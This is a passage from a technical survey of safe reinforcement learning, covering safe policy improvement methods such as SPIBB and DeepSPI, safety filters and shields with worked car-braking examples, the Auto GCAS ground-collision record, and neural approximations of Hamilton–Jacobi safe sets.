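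The robust MDP did even worse. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where data were plentiful, instead of heading for the goal, like the courier who stays at home for a certain 2. A method that subtracts a penalty for rarely tried actions did very well on average with a penalty setting of 0.003. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 0.004 it also stayed in the middle. A designer who can't test policies on the real system would have trouble finding the right setting.

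In tests on randomly generated MDPs with 50 states, only the SPIBB methods avoided bad results in the worst 1% of runs when the baseline was close to optimal. When the baseline was poor, almost any change improved on it, and SPIBB was needlessly cautious with small datasets.

Laroche and colleagues also combined SPIBB with a neural network to steer a simulated helicopter. Exact states never recur in such a task, so they replaced the counts with a measure of how many recorded states were nearby. Over 300 runs, a standard deep learning method made the baseline worse on average. SPIBB improved the average, and with a threshold of at least 8 it also improved the worst 10% of runs. The proof covers only finite MDPs with true counts, so it doesn't apply to this experiment.

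### An error in a later safety proof

A fixed threshold treats 49 samples very differently from 50. Nadjahi, Laroche and Tachet des Combes (2019) proposed *Soft-SPIBB*, which lets the policy change everywhere but limits the total change in each state. Changes to uncertain actions use up more of the allowance:

Σₐ e(s, a) · |π(s, a) − b(s, a)| ≤ ε

where e(s, a) measures the uncertainty about a pair and shrinks with the square root of its sample count. Nadjahi and colleagues claimed that the method was provably safe, and at least two later works repeated the claim.

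*Safe Policy Improvement Approaches on Discrete Markov Decision Processes* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the claim does not hold. One of the two theorems behind it needs a condition that the algorithm doesn't enforce. The other assumes that uncertainty grows little from one step to the next, with the expected uncertainty about the next state-action pair less than 1/γ times the uncertainty about the current one.

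The assumption fails whenever the data split across several branches. Suppose 100 recorded visits to a junction split evenly between four roads. Each road then has 25 visits, and its uncertainty is twice the junction's. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows an increase of only about 5%. For any γ above 0.71, a junction with two equally likely exits violates it. Scholl and colleagues also checked the random MDPs that Nadjahi and colleagues had used and, for γ above 0.6, found none where the assumption held for every state-action pair.

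The error invalidates the proof, but the algorithm may still work well in practice. Scholl and colleagues repaired the algorithm by adding the missing condition to the optimisation. In every state, the new policy must choose actions that are at least as good on average as the baseline's, judged by the returns that followed those actions in the data. The repaired version loses at most εV/(1 − γ) with probability 1 − δ, and in tests it performed almost as well as the original.

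However, those tests provide little evidence about the repaired guarantee. The best settings on the random MDPs were ε = 2 and δ = 1, and with δ = 1 the theorem holds only with a probability of at least zero.

In the comparison, methods that penalised uncertain actions usually had the best average return on the random MDPs and on a simulated river, where a boat earns more the closer it gets to a waterfall. Methods that restricted the policy, as SPIBB does, usually did better in the worst 1% of runs, especially with little data. The best of the SPIBB family in both tests was another relaxed version without a proof.

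### Needing fewer samples

If real data can't meet the theoretical thresholds, a designer can try to get more information from each sample. Engelen and colleagues pool the counts of state-action pairs that are known to have the same unknown probabilities, like the floors in the earlier example where the robot slipped equally often. Thirty steps on one floor and 40 on another then meet a threshold of 50, so the policy can change on both. In a gridworld and in a game of rock-paper-scissors against a biased opponent, pooling reduced the data needed by more than a factor of 100.

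They also remove actions that cannot be optimal whatever the probabilities are. They can reject an action without any data if its best possible outcome is worse than what another action guarantees. This gave a similar saving in two other games, Taxi and Pac-Man. A more exact version of the check was impractical, because one solver took six hours to show that a single pair could not be removed, and another had not finished after twelve.

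Pooling can make the worst runs worse because an unlucky sample distorts the estimates for many states at once. In three of the games, some runs fell further below the baseline than with ordinary SPIBB. Engelen and colleagues note that all these losses were within the permitted ζ, but ζ was about 2,895 in Taxi, so the theorem allowed very large losses there. Raising the threshold from 200 to 1,000 in rock-paper-scissors made the bad runs milder while preserving the reduction in data needed.

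Simão (2023), in *Safe Online and Offline Reinforcement Learning*, uses a different kind of structure, which is that each variable in many systems depends on only a few others. For example, a machine's temperature depends on its load but not on the colour of the part it is making. Observations of one state therefore give information about many others, including some that are absent from the data. Simão reports needing orders of magnitude less data than methods that ignore this structure.

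A learned policy can also defer to the baseline where good policies disagree, instead of relying on sample counts. In *Policy Learning with Abstention*, Sawarni, Jin and colleagues (2026) study one-off decisions, such as whether to treat a patient. They use half the data to find the rules that perform about as well as the best one, and the learned policy abstains where those rules disagree. If all the good rules treat patients over 60 and none treats patients under 40, but they disagree about patients in between, the learned policy decides for the first two groups and leaves the rest to an expert or a trusted default.

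When abstaining scores slightly better than a random guess, the shortfall from the best rule shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n for n patients, compared with 1/√n for ordinary methods. Ten times as much data then reduces the bound on this shortfall about tenfold instead of threefold.

### Deep SPI

The methods so far learn once from a fixed dataset. In *Deep SPI*, Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025) consider an agent that keeps acting and learning, so its current policy is the baseline for the next update. A neural network compresses the images the agent sees into short descriptions, and a *world model* predicts the next description and the reward.

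Learning all this at once can go wrong in two ways. The world model may be badly wrong about places the current policy rarely visits. In one example, it predicts a reward of 20 where the real rewards are negative, and a planner that relies on it goes straight there. The compressed description can also merge two situations that make no difference under the current policy but would under a new one. For example, a driver who always goes straight on doesn't need to distinguish a junction with a side road from one with a cliff edge, but she would if she started turning.

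Both problems get worse when the policy changes abruptly. Delgrange and colleagues therefore require the ratio of each action's new probability to its old one, in every state, to lie between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2. With C = 1.1, a probability of 0.5 can move to anything from 0.45 to 0.55 in one update. A probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.011, and needs at least 42 updates to reach 0.5. For finite MDPs, they prove that such updates never make the policy worse and eventually lead to an optimal one, provided that the agent knows exactly how much better or worse each action is than the current policy.

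With a learned world model, the real gain is at least the gain the model predicts minus an error term. This term is proportional to the model's average prediction error on data from the current policy, so the agent can estimate it without visiting every state. The term also grows with episode length and update size. This bound applies only if the ratio of new to old probabilities stays below 1/γ.

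At γ = 0.99, an action's probability can therefore rise by only about 1% per update. If it rises by 0.5%, episodes last 1,000 steps and the combined prediction error is 0.001, the error term is about 299. With rewards between −1 and 1, discounted returns lie between −100 and 100, so the guarantee would be uninformative unless the model were far more accurate.

The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set proportion. Designers commonly set this proportion to 10% or 20%, well above the theorem's 1%, and PPO doesn't strictly enforce it. DeepSPI adds the world model's prediction errors to the quantity PPO optimises, so the same restraint applies to changes in the compressed description.

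Delgrange and colleagues tested the idea in a small maze with two corridors. Going up at the end of one earned a large reward, but going up at the end of the other, which the agent rarely entered, incurred a much larger loss. PPO's network gave the two ends the same representation, so its agent always went right and earned about 4.8. DeepSPI distinguished between them and earned about 8.

The DeepSPI experiments used 57 Atari games, with random delays at the start and a 30% chance at each step that the game would repeat the previous action. DeepSPI scored better overall than both PPO and a version of PPO that learned a world model without the restraint. It also predicted what would happen next more accurately than that version. A variant that learned its policy from imagined games made progress on several of the Atari games, but its median score was below PPO's.

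These scores show that the restraint doesn't hinder learning, but they don't measure how often an update made the policy worse, which a safety guarantee would have to limit.

### When the baseline, the data or the return misleads

These guarantees are all relative to the baseline. If a hospital's current treatment policy causes unnecessary deaths, a new policy that causes just as many counts as safe. Small permitted losses can also accumulate when each new policy becomes the next baseline. Ten updates that each lose 0.02 would take the grid agent from 0.4 to 0.2. Thomas and colleagues avoid this in their experiments by comparing every new policy's return with the original policy's.

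The designer also has to know the baseline policy. But in dialogue systems, drug trials and farming, people often make the decisions, and nobody can specify the probabilities of their actions. Simão shows that SPIBB can estimate these probabilities from the data and still have a guarantee.

A harder problem is that people may act on information that is missing from the data. If doctors give drug B mainly to patients who look strong, B's patients will do well even if the drug is useless. More records of the same kind only make a planner more confident in the wrong conclusion, and a sample threshold can't detect the problem. Sawarni and colleagues state that their method assumes no such hidden influences. Thomas and colleagues warn that their guarantees are only approximate if the world changes after the data were collected.

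Copying the baseline protects against actions it rarely took, but not against rare consequences of actions it took often enough to meet the sample threshold. A sample large enough to estimate the average well may still be too small to include a rare accident. Suppose a baseline courier crosses the railway tracks on one trip in ten, and each crossing has a 1% chance of a collision. With a threshold of 20, there is an 82% chance that 20 recorded crossings include no collision. SPIBB may then estimate that crossing is both quick and harmless and choose it on every trip, which raises the collision rate tenfold.

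Even with perfect data, a policy can pass an improvement test and still be less safe than the baseline if the return undervalues safety. In the earlier courier example, crossing the bridge earned between 9.45 and 9.89 on average, and crossing the tracks earned at least 16.4. If the bridge is the baseline, crossing the tracks passes even the strictest test, since its worst case is more than 6 above the bridge's best case. Switching would raise the accident risk from at most 0.5% per trip to as much as 3%.

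Simão recommends using a constrained MDP to keep safety separate from reward. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Thomas and colleagues, 2021) adds safety constraints to SPIBB in this way. A designer who has a safe set can also limit the search to actions that the set's least restrictive controller permits.

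## Safety filters that override a learned policy

A designer can also enforce this restriction while the system runs, whatever policy chooses the actions. Learned policies especially need this enforcement. Schoellig and colleagues' comparison of methods lists no built-in guarantee for model-free reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards without a model of the dynamics.

A *safety filter* adds a guarantee from outside the policy. It checks each action the policy proposes and allows it only if the next state is certain to stay in the safe set. Otherwise, it substitutes another action, often from a *fallback policy* such as full braking. The policy can be a person or a neural network that nobody understands, because the filter checks only the proposed action.

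Suppose the car is 60 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second, its brakes can always slow it by 4 metres per second squared, and its computer chooses an action every half second. Accelerating at 2 metres per second squared would leave it 49.75 metres from the wall at 21 metres per second. It would then need 55.1 metres to stop, so the filter blocks that action. Coasting would leave it 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, which is exactly the distance it needs to stop, so the filter allows it.

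### Four kinds of filter

Engineers build safety filters in four main ways, which differ in what the designer needs beforehand and in what happens when the policy tries to accelerate at 60 metres.

| Filter | What the designer needs | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Switch | A safe set and a fallback policy | Brakes at 4 m/s² |
| Barrier filter | A barrier function | Brakes at about 2 m/s² |
| Predictive filter | A model that can test an escape plan | Coasts, or brakes at 4 m/s² |
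| Shield | A finite model | Coasts or brakes, as the policy prefers |

The switch is the simplest. Lui Sha and colleagues developed a version called the *Simplex architecture* in the 1990s. A complex controller with good performance normally runs the system, and a simple, verified controller takes over when the state is about to leave the region from which the simple one can recover. The *least restrictive switch* does the same with the largest possible region, the safe set. With the safety value function V, it lets the proposed action u through if

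min_d V(f(x, u, d)) ≥ 0

and otherwise takes the action with the highest guaranteed V. It never interferes without need, but when it does interfere, it can do so violently.

A *control barrier function* B makes the intervention gradual. Like V, it is nonnegative only on states that the filter can keep safe, but the filter also limits how fast it may fall. For example, the designer might require that at least half of it remain after each step:

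min_d B(f(x, u, d)) ≥ ½B(x)

The filter picks the action closest to the proposal among those that satisfy this condition. For the car we can use B = V, which is 10 at 60 metres. B must be at least 5 after half a second, so the car has to brake at about 2 metres per second squared. At 70 metres, where V is 20, it could coast. The barrier filter therefore slows the car gently at first, while the switch would let it coast until it had to brake fully. But the barrier filter also rules out some safe actions, such as coasting at 60 metres.

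B must be chosen so that there is always an available action that satisfies the inequality. Distance to the wall fails this condition because braking is limited. If the car is 10 metres from the wall and travelling at 20 metres per second, full braking leaves it only half a metre away after half a second, but the inequality requires 5 metres.

When the action enters the dynamics linearly, finding the closest allowed action is a *quadratic program*, which computers can solve quickly. Dallas, Lew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* that standard barrier functions can intervene abruptly or too late because they use only the current state. Their own barrier function is a neural approximation of a Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which accounts for the future. They tested it on a race car with a human driver, who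 had to enter each turn slowly enough to stay on the track. Each filtering step took about 3 milliseconds.

Gradual intervention can also make up for errors in V. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* shows that the safety value function is itself a valid barrier function. It also reports 50 trials of a simulated four-legged robot with 36 state variables, under a disturbance trained to make the robot fail. The robot stayed safe in 100% of trials with a barrier filter, 38% with a switch and 16% with no filter. The switch would also have been safe with an exact V, so the gap between the two presumably comes from errors in the learned V. A switch does nothing until the state reaches the boundary, where a small error matters most.

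A *predictive filter* checks whether the proposed action, followed by an escape plan, ends somewhere the system can stay safely. It needs no safe set. Accelerating for half a second and then braking would end 5.4 metres beyond the wall, while coasting for half a second and then braking would stop just in time. This is the trusted policy oversight that Amodei and colleagues proposed for safe exploration.

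In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Black-Box Reachability Analysis*, Selim, Alanwar and colleagues (2022) build such a filter for robots whose dynamics are unknown. At each step, the learned policy proposes a sequence of actions. For each step of this plan, the filter uses recorded data to compute a zonotope that contains every state the robot could reach. If a zonotope touches an obstacle, the filter tries to adjust the plan, and if it can't find a safe adjustment, the robot brakes. Each accepted plan ends with a braking manoeuvre, so the robot always has a way to stop that the filter has already checked.

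The method assumes that the robot can stop and stay stopped, that the noise is bounded, and that the designer has an upper bound on how sharply the dynamics can vary. An aircraft can't stop in mid-air, but Selim and colleagues note that it can circle. A predictive filter can also block safe actions if its escape plan is too limited. For example, a car 49 metres from the wall at 20 metres per second can't brake in time, but it might be able to swerve into an empty lane. A filter that uses only braking as its escape plan would have kept the car from reaching that position at that speed.

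A *shield* is a filter for a finite model. It computes the permitted actions for every state in advance, and the policy can choose freely among them. Early shields combined a model with rules in *temporal logic*, a language for statements about the order of events, such as "keep the valve shut until the pump has stopped". If the model simplifies a continuous system, the shield's guarantee also depends on the simplification being valid.

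### What the guarantee rests on

The proof that a safety filter works is by induction. If the state is in the safe set now, either the proposed action or the filter's substitute keeps it there at the next step, where the same argument applies again. The difficulty is entirely in the proof's six premises.

The system must start in the safe set. If the filter switches on when the car is 45 metres from the wall and moving at 20 metres per second, no action can guarantee a stop. Designers can often avoid this by starting the system at rest, but that is harder when a person hands over control at speed. The filter can then check V before accepting control, but if V is negative, it can only brake fully.

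The guarantee holds only while the **disturbance stays within its bound**. Suppose ice reduces the braking to 3 metres per second squared. A car that coasts to the 50-metre limit before braking will hit the wall at 10 metres per second. If the designer plans for ice, the car must start braking at 66.7 metres on every road. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* treats the bound as part of the system's *operational design domain*, the conditions in which it is supposed to work. The operator then knows when to rely on the guarantee, but a person or a monitoring system still has to notice when conditions change.

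The **safe set must be correct**. Numerical methods can overestimate or underestimate it, and learned approximations can make larger errors. The designer can use a smaller set that is easier to verify, but that set must also be controlled invariant, so an arbitrary part of the safe set may not work. In the corridor, {4} works because the robot can stay there by always moving forward. {3} doesn't work because the robot leaves it by moving forward when there is no push, or by standing still when there is one.

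The filter also needs the true state. If the speedometer shows 19 metres per second when the car is doing 20, the filter calculates a stopping distance of only 45.1 metres, and a car that starts braking that far from the wall hits it at about 6 metres per second. When the sensor error has a known limit, the filter can use the highest speed consistent with the reading. With an error of up to 1 metre per second, a reading of 20 then requires 55.1 metres. This margin doesn't help if a camera misses a pedestrian altogether. Selim and colleagues assume that the robot senses all obstacles accurately and instantly, and leave perception errors to future work.

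Even a correct decision has to take effect in time. At 20 metres per second, a half-second delay means the car travels another 10 metres before braking, so instead of stopping at the wall it hits it at about 9 metres per second. If the delay has a known limit, the filter can check the state the car will be in when the brakes respond. The race car's filter needs 3 milliseconds, in which a car moving at 20 metres per second travels only 6 centimetres. A filter that checks only at fixed times can also miss a collision between checks, for example when a fast drone is on one side of a thin wall at one check and on the other side at the next. To rule that out, the designer has to bound the motion between checks.

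Finally, the **failure set must be complete**, because the filter only guards against accidents that the designer included. The car may stop short of the wall and be hit by the truck behind. To cover both dangers, the designer has to compute one safe set for them together, which may be smaller than the overlap of the two separate safe sets. Running a separate filter for each danger isn't enough, because the filters can conflict. If an aircraft has to climb to clear a hill but stay low to avoid another aircraft, each filter blocks the only action the other allows.

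### Learning with a filter in the loop

A filter can protect a system during training as well as afterwards. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proved that filtering during training need not limit what the agent can learn, a concern researchers had raised.

They compare two problems. In the first, the agent looks for the policy with the highest return among those that never fail. In the second, the agent may propose anything, but every proposal passes through a filter that changes an action only if it could take the state out of the safe set. Oh and colleagues proved three things about the second problem:

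- The system stays safe throughout training, whatever the learning algorithm does.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary MDPs also converges here.
- A policy whose return is within ε of the best in the filtered problem is, when run through the same filter, within ε of the best safe policy.

The third result holds because the reward and the next state depend only on the action that comes out of the filter, so every policy in the filtered problem behaves exactly like some safe policy. The filter also leaves every safe policy unchanged, so the two problems offer the same returns.

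The second half of that argument requires a perfect filter. If the filter assumes the car brakes at 3 metres per second squared when it can always brake at 4 or more, the filter also changes some safe actions, and the agent can learn only the best of the remaining policies. The theorem also assumes that the dynamics and rewards don't change over time and that every episode starts in the safe set. It doesn't cover how long learning takes or, because it compares the agent only with the best safe policy, how much return a designer gives up by requiring safety.

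A filter added after training can cause *chattering*, in which the policy keeps proposing unsafe actions and the filter keeps overriding them. Suppose a car is 60 metres from a wall and approaching it at 20 metres per second. The policy always accelerates at 2 metres per second squared, and the filter applies full braking whenever accelerating would be unsafe. The car brakes hard for two seconds, accelerates for half a second and then brakes to a halt about 60 centimetres from the wall, which is safe but uncomfortable for passengers.

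Training with the filter in place can remove chattering, because the agent is rewarded for what the car actually did. If the reward includes comfort, the agent has a reason to slow down before the filter forces it to. Otherwise, a jerky ride may be optimal, and the theorem does not rule it out.

An agent trained with the filter may come to rely on it. If the filter always turns the car away from a pillar, the agent is never penalized for driving at it and has no incentive to stop. Oh and colleagues therefore recommend deploying the policy and the filter together. If the filter later fails, or an engineer removes it to save computing power, the policy may be more dangerous than one that learned from its crashes.

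Selim and colleagues reduce this incentive by penalising the agent for each unsafe proposal. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, since the best safe policy never incurs it. But an agent that explores by varying its actions at random will sometimes incur the penalty near the boundary, and may learn to stay further away than it needs to.

Oh and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car with two driven wheels, in a square enclosure. In one task it had to reach a goal without hitting any of four pillars. In the other it had to drive round a circle as fast as possible without crossing the walls. They trained it with soft actor-critic, a standard learning algorithm, under two kinds of filter:

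- A switch that relied on a learned safety value function reduced the number of violations but did not eliminate them.
- A predictive filter, which simulated the proposed action followed by the fallback policy and checked that the car came to a stop, had no violations in five runs of either task.

Both filters were safer than two comparison methods, one that ended the episode after each violation and one that limited the expected cost of violations, and they matched or exceeded the returns of both. In the circle task, the predictive filter led to the fastest learning and a clearly higher return than the others. A filter can't create better policies than those already available, so the higher return must come from a difference in the learning process. Oh and colleagues suggest that without a filter, driving fast near a wall leads to many crashes, so the agent gets less useful experience.

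The zero-violation result depends on the filter's simulation matching the car's actual motion. This is easy when the car is also simulated, but much harder on a road.

### Shields computed from recorded data

A designer who has only records of an existing policy may have no model from which to compute a filter. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compute a shield from such records and combine it with safe policy improvement.

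They first build an interval MDP. For a transition out of a state-action pair with N recorded visits, the interval extends either side of the estimated probability by

√( ln(2/δ) / (2N) )

where δ is the permitted chance of error for that transition. For each action, they then compute the worst-case probability that the agent reaches a target without entering an unsafe state, assuming that it acts as safely as possible afterwards. The shield permits the action if this probability exceeds 1 − θ, where θ is the acceptable risk.

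This addresses the weakness of SPIBB in the courier example, where 20 railway crossings without a collision could make crossing look harmless. With N = 20 and δ = 0.05, the interval extends 0.30 above the estimate. The worst-case collision rate is therefore at least 30%, and a shield with θ = 0.01 blocks the crossing.

The same formula makes the shield so conservative that it would require more than 18,000 recorded crossings before allowing another, even if all of them had gone well. The designer must also know beforehand which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible. If the designer doesn't specify that crossing can lead to a collision, the model leaves collisions out.

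The shield applies to both the baseline and the new policy. Suppose a doctor gives 60% of patients drug A, 30% drug B and 10% drug C, and the shield rules out C. The method divides C's share equally between A and B, so the shielded baseline gives A to 65% and B to 35%. SPIBB then improves on this policy as usual. Its guarantee is relative to the shielded baseline, so the final policy can have a lower return than the doctor's original one if C was effective as well as risky.

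Galesloot and colleagues ran 1,000 trials on each of four problems, with fresh data each time. They added the shield to SPIBB and to a method that penalises uncertain actions.

| Problem | States | θ | Result with the shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boat near a waterfall | 26 | 0.2 | Average return stayed above zero |
| Random MDPs with traps | 50 | 0.2 | Average return began slightly below zero, but above that of the unshielded methods |
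| Slippery grid with holes | 64 | 0.2 | Hardly any policy had a negative return |
| Pac-Man with two ghosts | about 118,000 | 0.01 | The worst 1% of runs beat the unshielded average for every amount of data |

The shield helped most when data were scarce. With little data on the slippery grid, the shielded policies often avoided the holes but didn't reach the goal, while the unshielded ones missed the goal and also risked falling in. With enough data, both reached similar returns. Some of the shield's advantage may come from the list of possible transitions, which it uses and ordinary SPIBB doesn't need.

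These results measure safety only indirectly. Only unsafe states have negative rewards, so a policy with a negative return must sometimes enter them. A policy with a positive return may enter them too, if it reaches the goal often enough to offset the penalties.

A "θ-safe policy" can also have a total risk above θ. The shield's risk estimate for each action assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible afterward, and it excludes the risks the agent has already taken. Suppose a shortcut has a 10% chance of a fall and otherwise returns the agent to its starting point, from which it can walk safely to the target. With θ = 0.2, the shield permits the shortcut every time, but an agent that takes it ten times has a 65% chance of falling. Galesloot and colleagues say they ignore past risk to keep the problem tractable.

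When no action in a state meets the threshold, the algorithm permits the safest one and others close to it, so the guarantee does not hold in that state. Because θ is fixed while the intervals narrow, the shield permits riskier actions as data accumulate. On some problems the shielded baseline therefore got worse as the dataset grew.

### The ground collision record

Since 2014, the US Air Force has used a safety filter called the *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, or Auto GCAS, which takes control from a fighter pilot when the aircraft is about to fly into the ground. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes. Typically the aircraft is undamaged before impact, but the pilot is distracted, disoriented or unconscious.

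The system is a predictive filter with a single escape plan. It predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Reserve Command, the recovery begins the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile. The system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up at about 5 g until the aircraft is clear of the ground, and then returns control to the pilot.

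Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* describes a student who passed out in a turn of more than 8 g. His F-16 fell from an altitude of over three miles to below 4,400 feet before its collision avoidance system pulled it out. Shapiro lists the system's requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. It makes sense to put not interfering ahead of preventing collisions, because fighter pilots often have to fly low on purpose and would have good reason to override a system that kept interrupting them. Not interfering is also the idea behind the least restrictive controller.

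Tests of Auto GCAS that ended in 2010 included 103 flights and 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the failure rate is below about 0.2% with 95% confidence. Shapiro reports that the system had saved four pilots in service by May 2016, and NASA reports eight within four and a half years of its introduction. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life-saving collision avoidance technology* put the total at 11 pilots and 10 aircraft after a save in July 2020. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives the highest count, 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. The Air Force originally expected the system to save ten lives over the remaining service life of the F-16 fleet.

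These are strong results, but a count of saves doesn't show how often the system pulled up unnecessarily or failed to prevent a crash. The programme has had problems with incomplete data before. The Air Force halted it in the 1990s on the basis of accident data, but Shapiro reports that when Colonel Pete Mapes reviewed the data in 2003, he found that they had no denominators. The case for the system became clear once he added flying hours. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* states that the system can prevent 98% of F-16 crashes of this kind, but does not explain how the figure was calculated.

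Auto GCAS also illustrates the premise about the failure set, because it does nothing to prevent mid-air collisions, which account for about 24% of F-16 losses. The Air Force Research Laboratory has developed a combined system that covers both ground and mid-air collisions, and flight-tested it in 2017. Aircraft using that system must exchange their positions and speeds to avoid each other, and the laboratory reported that no suitable data link was available for use in service.

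A learned policy may need a safety filter to intervene far more often than a pilot does. Pilots already try to avoid the ground, and across more than 600 aircraft they have needed saving about a dozen times. A learned policy that gets more reward near the boundary of the safe set may need overriding every minute. If the filter fails on one override in 1,000, a policy overridden that often will have an accident about every 17 hours.

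## Learned approximations of the safe set

A switch or a barrier filter needs a safety value function V. Computing V on a grid is feasible only for systems with up to about six state variables, and a walking robot can have 36. A neural network can instead represent V with a fixed set of adjustable weights and be evaluated at any state without storing a grid. Its values are approximate, so the designer also has to determine how large the errors are.

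### Fitting the differential equation

Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, train a network to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Isaacs equation directly. The network takes a state and a time and returns a value. Nobody has to supply correct values for it to copy, because the equation itself reveals the errors. At randomly chosen states and times, the computer differentiates the network's output, evaluates

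min{ ∂V/∂t + H(x, ∇V), h(x) − V }

and adjusts the weights to bring the result closer to zero.

Suppose the car is approaching a wall at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 4 metres per second squared, and the network returns only the distance to the wall for a long horizon. H is then −20, as at the start of the grid calculation, so the expression is −20 instead of zero. With the correct value, s − v²/8, the effect of full braking exactly offsets the effect of the lost distance, and the expression is zero.

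The equation alone doesn't determine V, because a network that returns −1 everywhere has zero derivatives and also satisfies it. Bansal and Tomlin therefore add a second term to the training loss, which penalizes any difference between V and h when no time remains. They first train only on that final moment, then gradually include earlier times.

The slopes of V must also be accurate, because they appear in the loss and determine the safest action. ReLU networks, the most common kind, are piecewise linear, so their slopes are constant within each piece and jump between pieces. Bansal and Tomlin instead use sine functions, which have smooth derivatives. They applied the method to a collision problem with nine state variables and a narrow-passage problem with ten. The amount of computation depends on how complicated the boundary of the safe set is, not directly on the number of variables.

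A designer can also use grid solutions of small problems as training data. Derajić does this for robots that need a value function for surroundings they have only just seen. The networks learn only the gap between h and V, which is never negative, so a state inside a known obstacle can never look safe, though a state too close to the obstacle still can. For the car, the gap is 50 metres. If the network returns 40, a car 45 metres from the wall gets a value of 5 and looks safe, although it can't be sure of stopping.

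### A recursion that a network can learn

Reinforcement learning needs only a simulator or recorded steps, not equations for the dynamics. One approach is to start from a guess and repeatedly replace V(x) with the right-hand side of the safety equation, but that equation has false solutions. In the corridor, for instance, V = −1 in every cell satisfies it, since min{h(x), −1} is −1 wherever h is at least −1. This solution implies that failure is unavoidable from every cell. The grid calculation avoids it by starting from h, but a network starts from random weights.

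The underlying problem is that the right-hand side is not a contraction. If two guesses differ by 1, their updated versions can still differ by 1, so errors need not die out. *λ-Reachability* (2026) describes the standard remedy, which Jaime Fisac and colleagues introduced in 2019. In the notation used here, with a disturbance, it is

V(x) = (1 − γ)h(x) + γ min{ h(x), maxᵤ min_d V(f(x, u, d)) }

When the discount factor γ is below 1, each update multiplies the difference between any two guesses by at most γ, so there is only one solution. With γ = 0.9, a false value of −1 in cell 4 of the corridor rises to −0.6, then −0.24, then 0.08, and converges to the correct value of 3.

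The network usually learns Q(x, u), the value of taking action u now and acting as safely as possible afterwards. After each step, the algorithm uses the next state it observed to compute the right-hand side, then moves Q towards it. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains that the contraction guarantees convergence to the unique solution. This guarantee holds when the algorithm stores a separate value for each state and action, but not in general when a neural network represents Q.

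Discounting also introduces an error in the value, which is always optimistic. Suppose a raft without a paddle drifts towards a waterfall, with a margin of 1 until it goes over and −1 afterwards. Its exact value is −1 from the start. With k steps to go, its discounted value is 1 − 2γᵏ, which is positive when the waterfall is at least 7 steps away for γ = 0.9, or at least 69 for γ = 0.99. The discounted solution approaches the exact one as γ approaches 1, but the contraction weakens and learning slows. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) discusses other discounted recursions that preserve the exact boundary of the reachable set.

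Another difficulty is that V depends only on the worst moment. If a robot hits one shelf hard and brushes two others, learning to avoid the light contacts doesn't improve V. Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call this a weak training signal. When no violation-free path is available, they instead minimise the discounted sum of violations, which rewards such improvements. For systems with random outcomes, they also train a network to estimate the probability of ever entering the failure set.

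### Training against a learned adversary

The recursion contains a minimum over disturbances, but a computer can't try every disturbance when someone can push the robot anywhere and in any direction. *ISAACS*, a method from 2023, trains a second network to find the worst one. *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* builds on this method and uses three networks. One estimates Q(x, u, d), the value after action u and disturbance d. A control network chooses u to make this estimate large, and a disturbance network receives u and chooses d to make it small. The disturbance network learns faster so that it keeps up with changes in the control network.

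A barrier filter needs more than this, since it must judge any action that the task policy might propose. A disturbance network that has trained against one good controller may respond poorly to a strange action. The researchers therefore trained another disturbance network against controllers from many stages of several training runs. In use, the filter's condition on an action u is

Q(x, u, d̃(x, u)) ≥ β(V(x))

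where d̃ is the learned disturbance and β sets how much of the current value must remain after the step. The filter needs no equations for the robot, and it consults the disturbance network instead of searching over every possible push.

The first test used a pendulum that had to stay within 60 degrees of upright. With only two state variables, the exact safe set could be computed on a grid, and the learned set nearly matched it. Two hand-designed barrier functions gave much smaller sets. All three filters kept the pendulum upright in 20 runs each against numerically computed worst-case disturbances, so the learned filter's advantage here was that it let the pendulum move more freely.

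In the harder test, a simulated four-legged robot received pushes of up to 50 newtons anywhere on its torso. A trial failed if a corner of the torso came within 10 centimetres of the ground. The robot failed in 62% of trials with a switch and in none with the barrier filter.

But the pushes came from the same disturbance network that the filter uses, so the filter already had a model of the disturbances it faced. The accompanying theorem covers only disturbance policies close to the learned one, and only if the learned one is locally the worst. Even for these pushes, 50 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 5.8% at 95% confidence. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (2026) reports that filters from this family have kept a four-legged robot upright while people pulled hard on it, a disturbance that did not come from the network.

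### Filters that work from camera images

For some failures, nobody can easily write down the state or the margin. A robot arm carrying an open container should not spill it, but the motion of the contents is hard to model. A *latent safety filter* works from camera images instead. *When World Models Lie* (2026) sets out the usual steps:

1. Train a world model that compresses each image into a short list of numbers, the *latent state*, and predicts the next latent state after an action.
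2. Label recorded images as failures or not, and train a classifier on them. Its output serves as the margin h.
3. Run the discounted recursion inside the world model to learn V and a fallback policy.
4. Use V, with a chosen threshold, in a switch between the task policy and the fallback policy.

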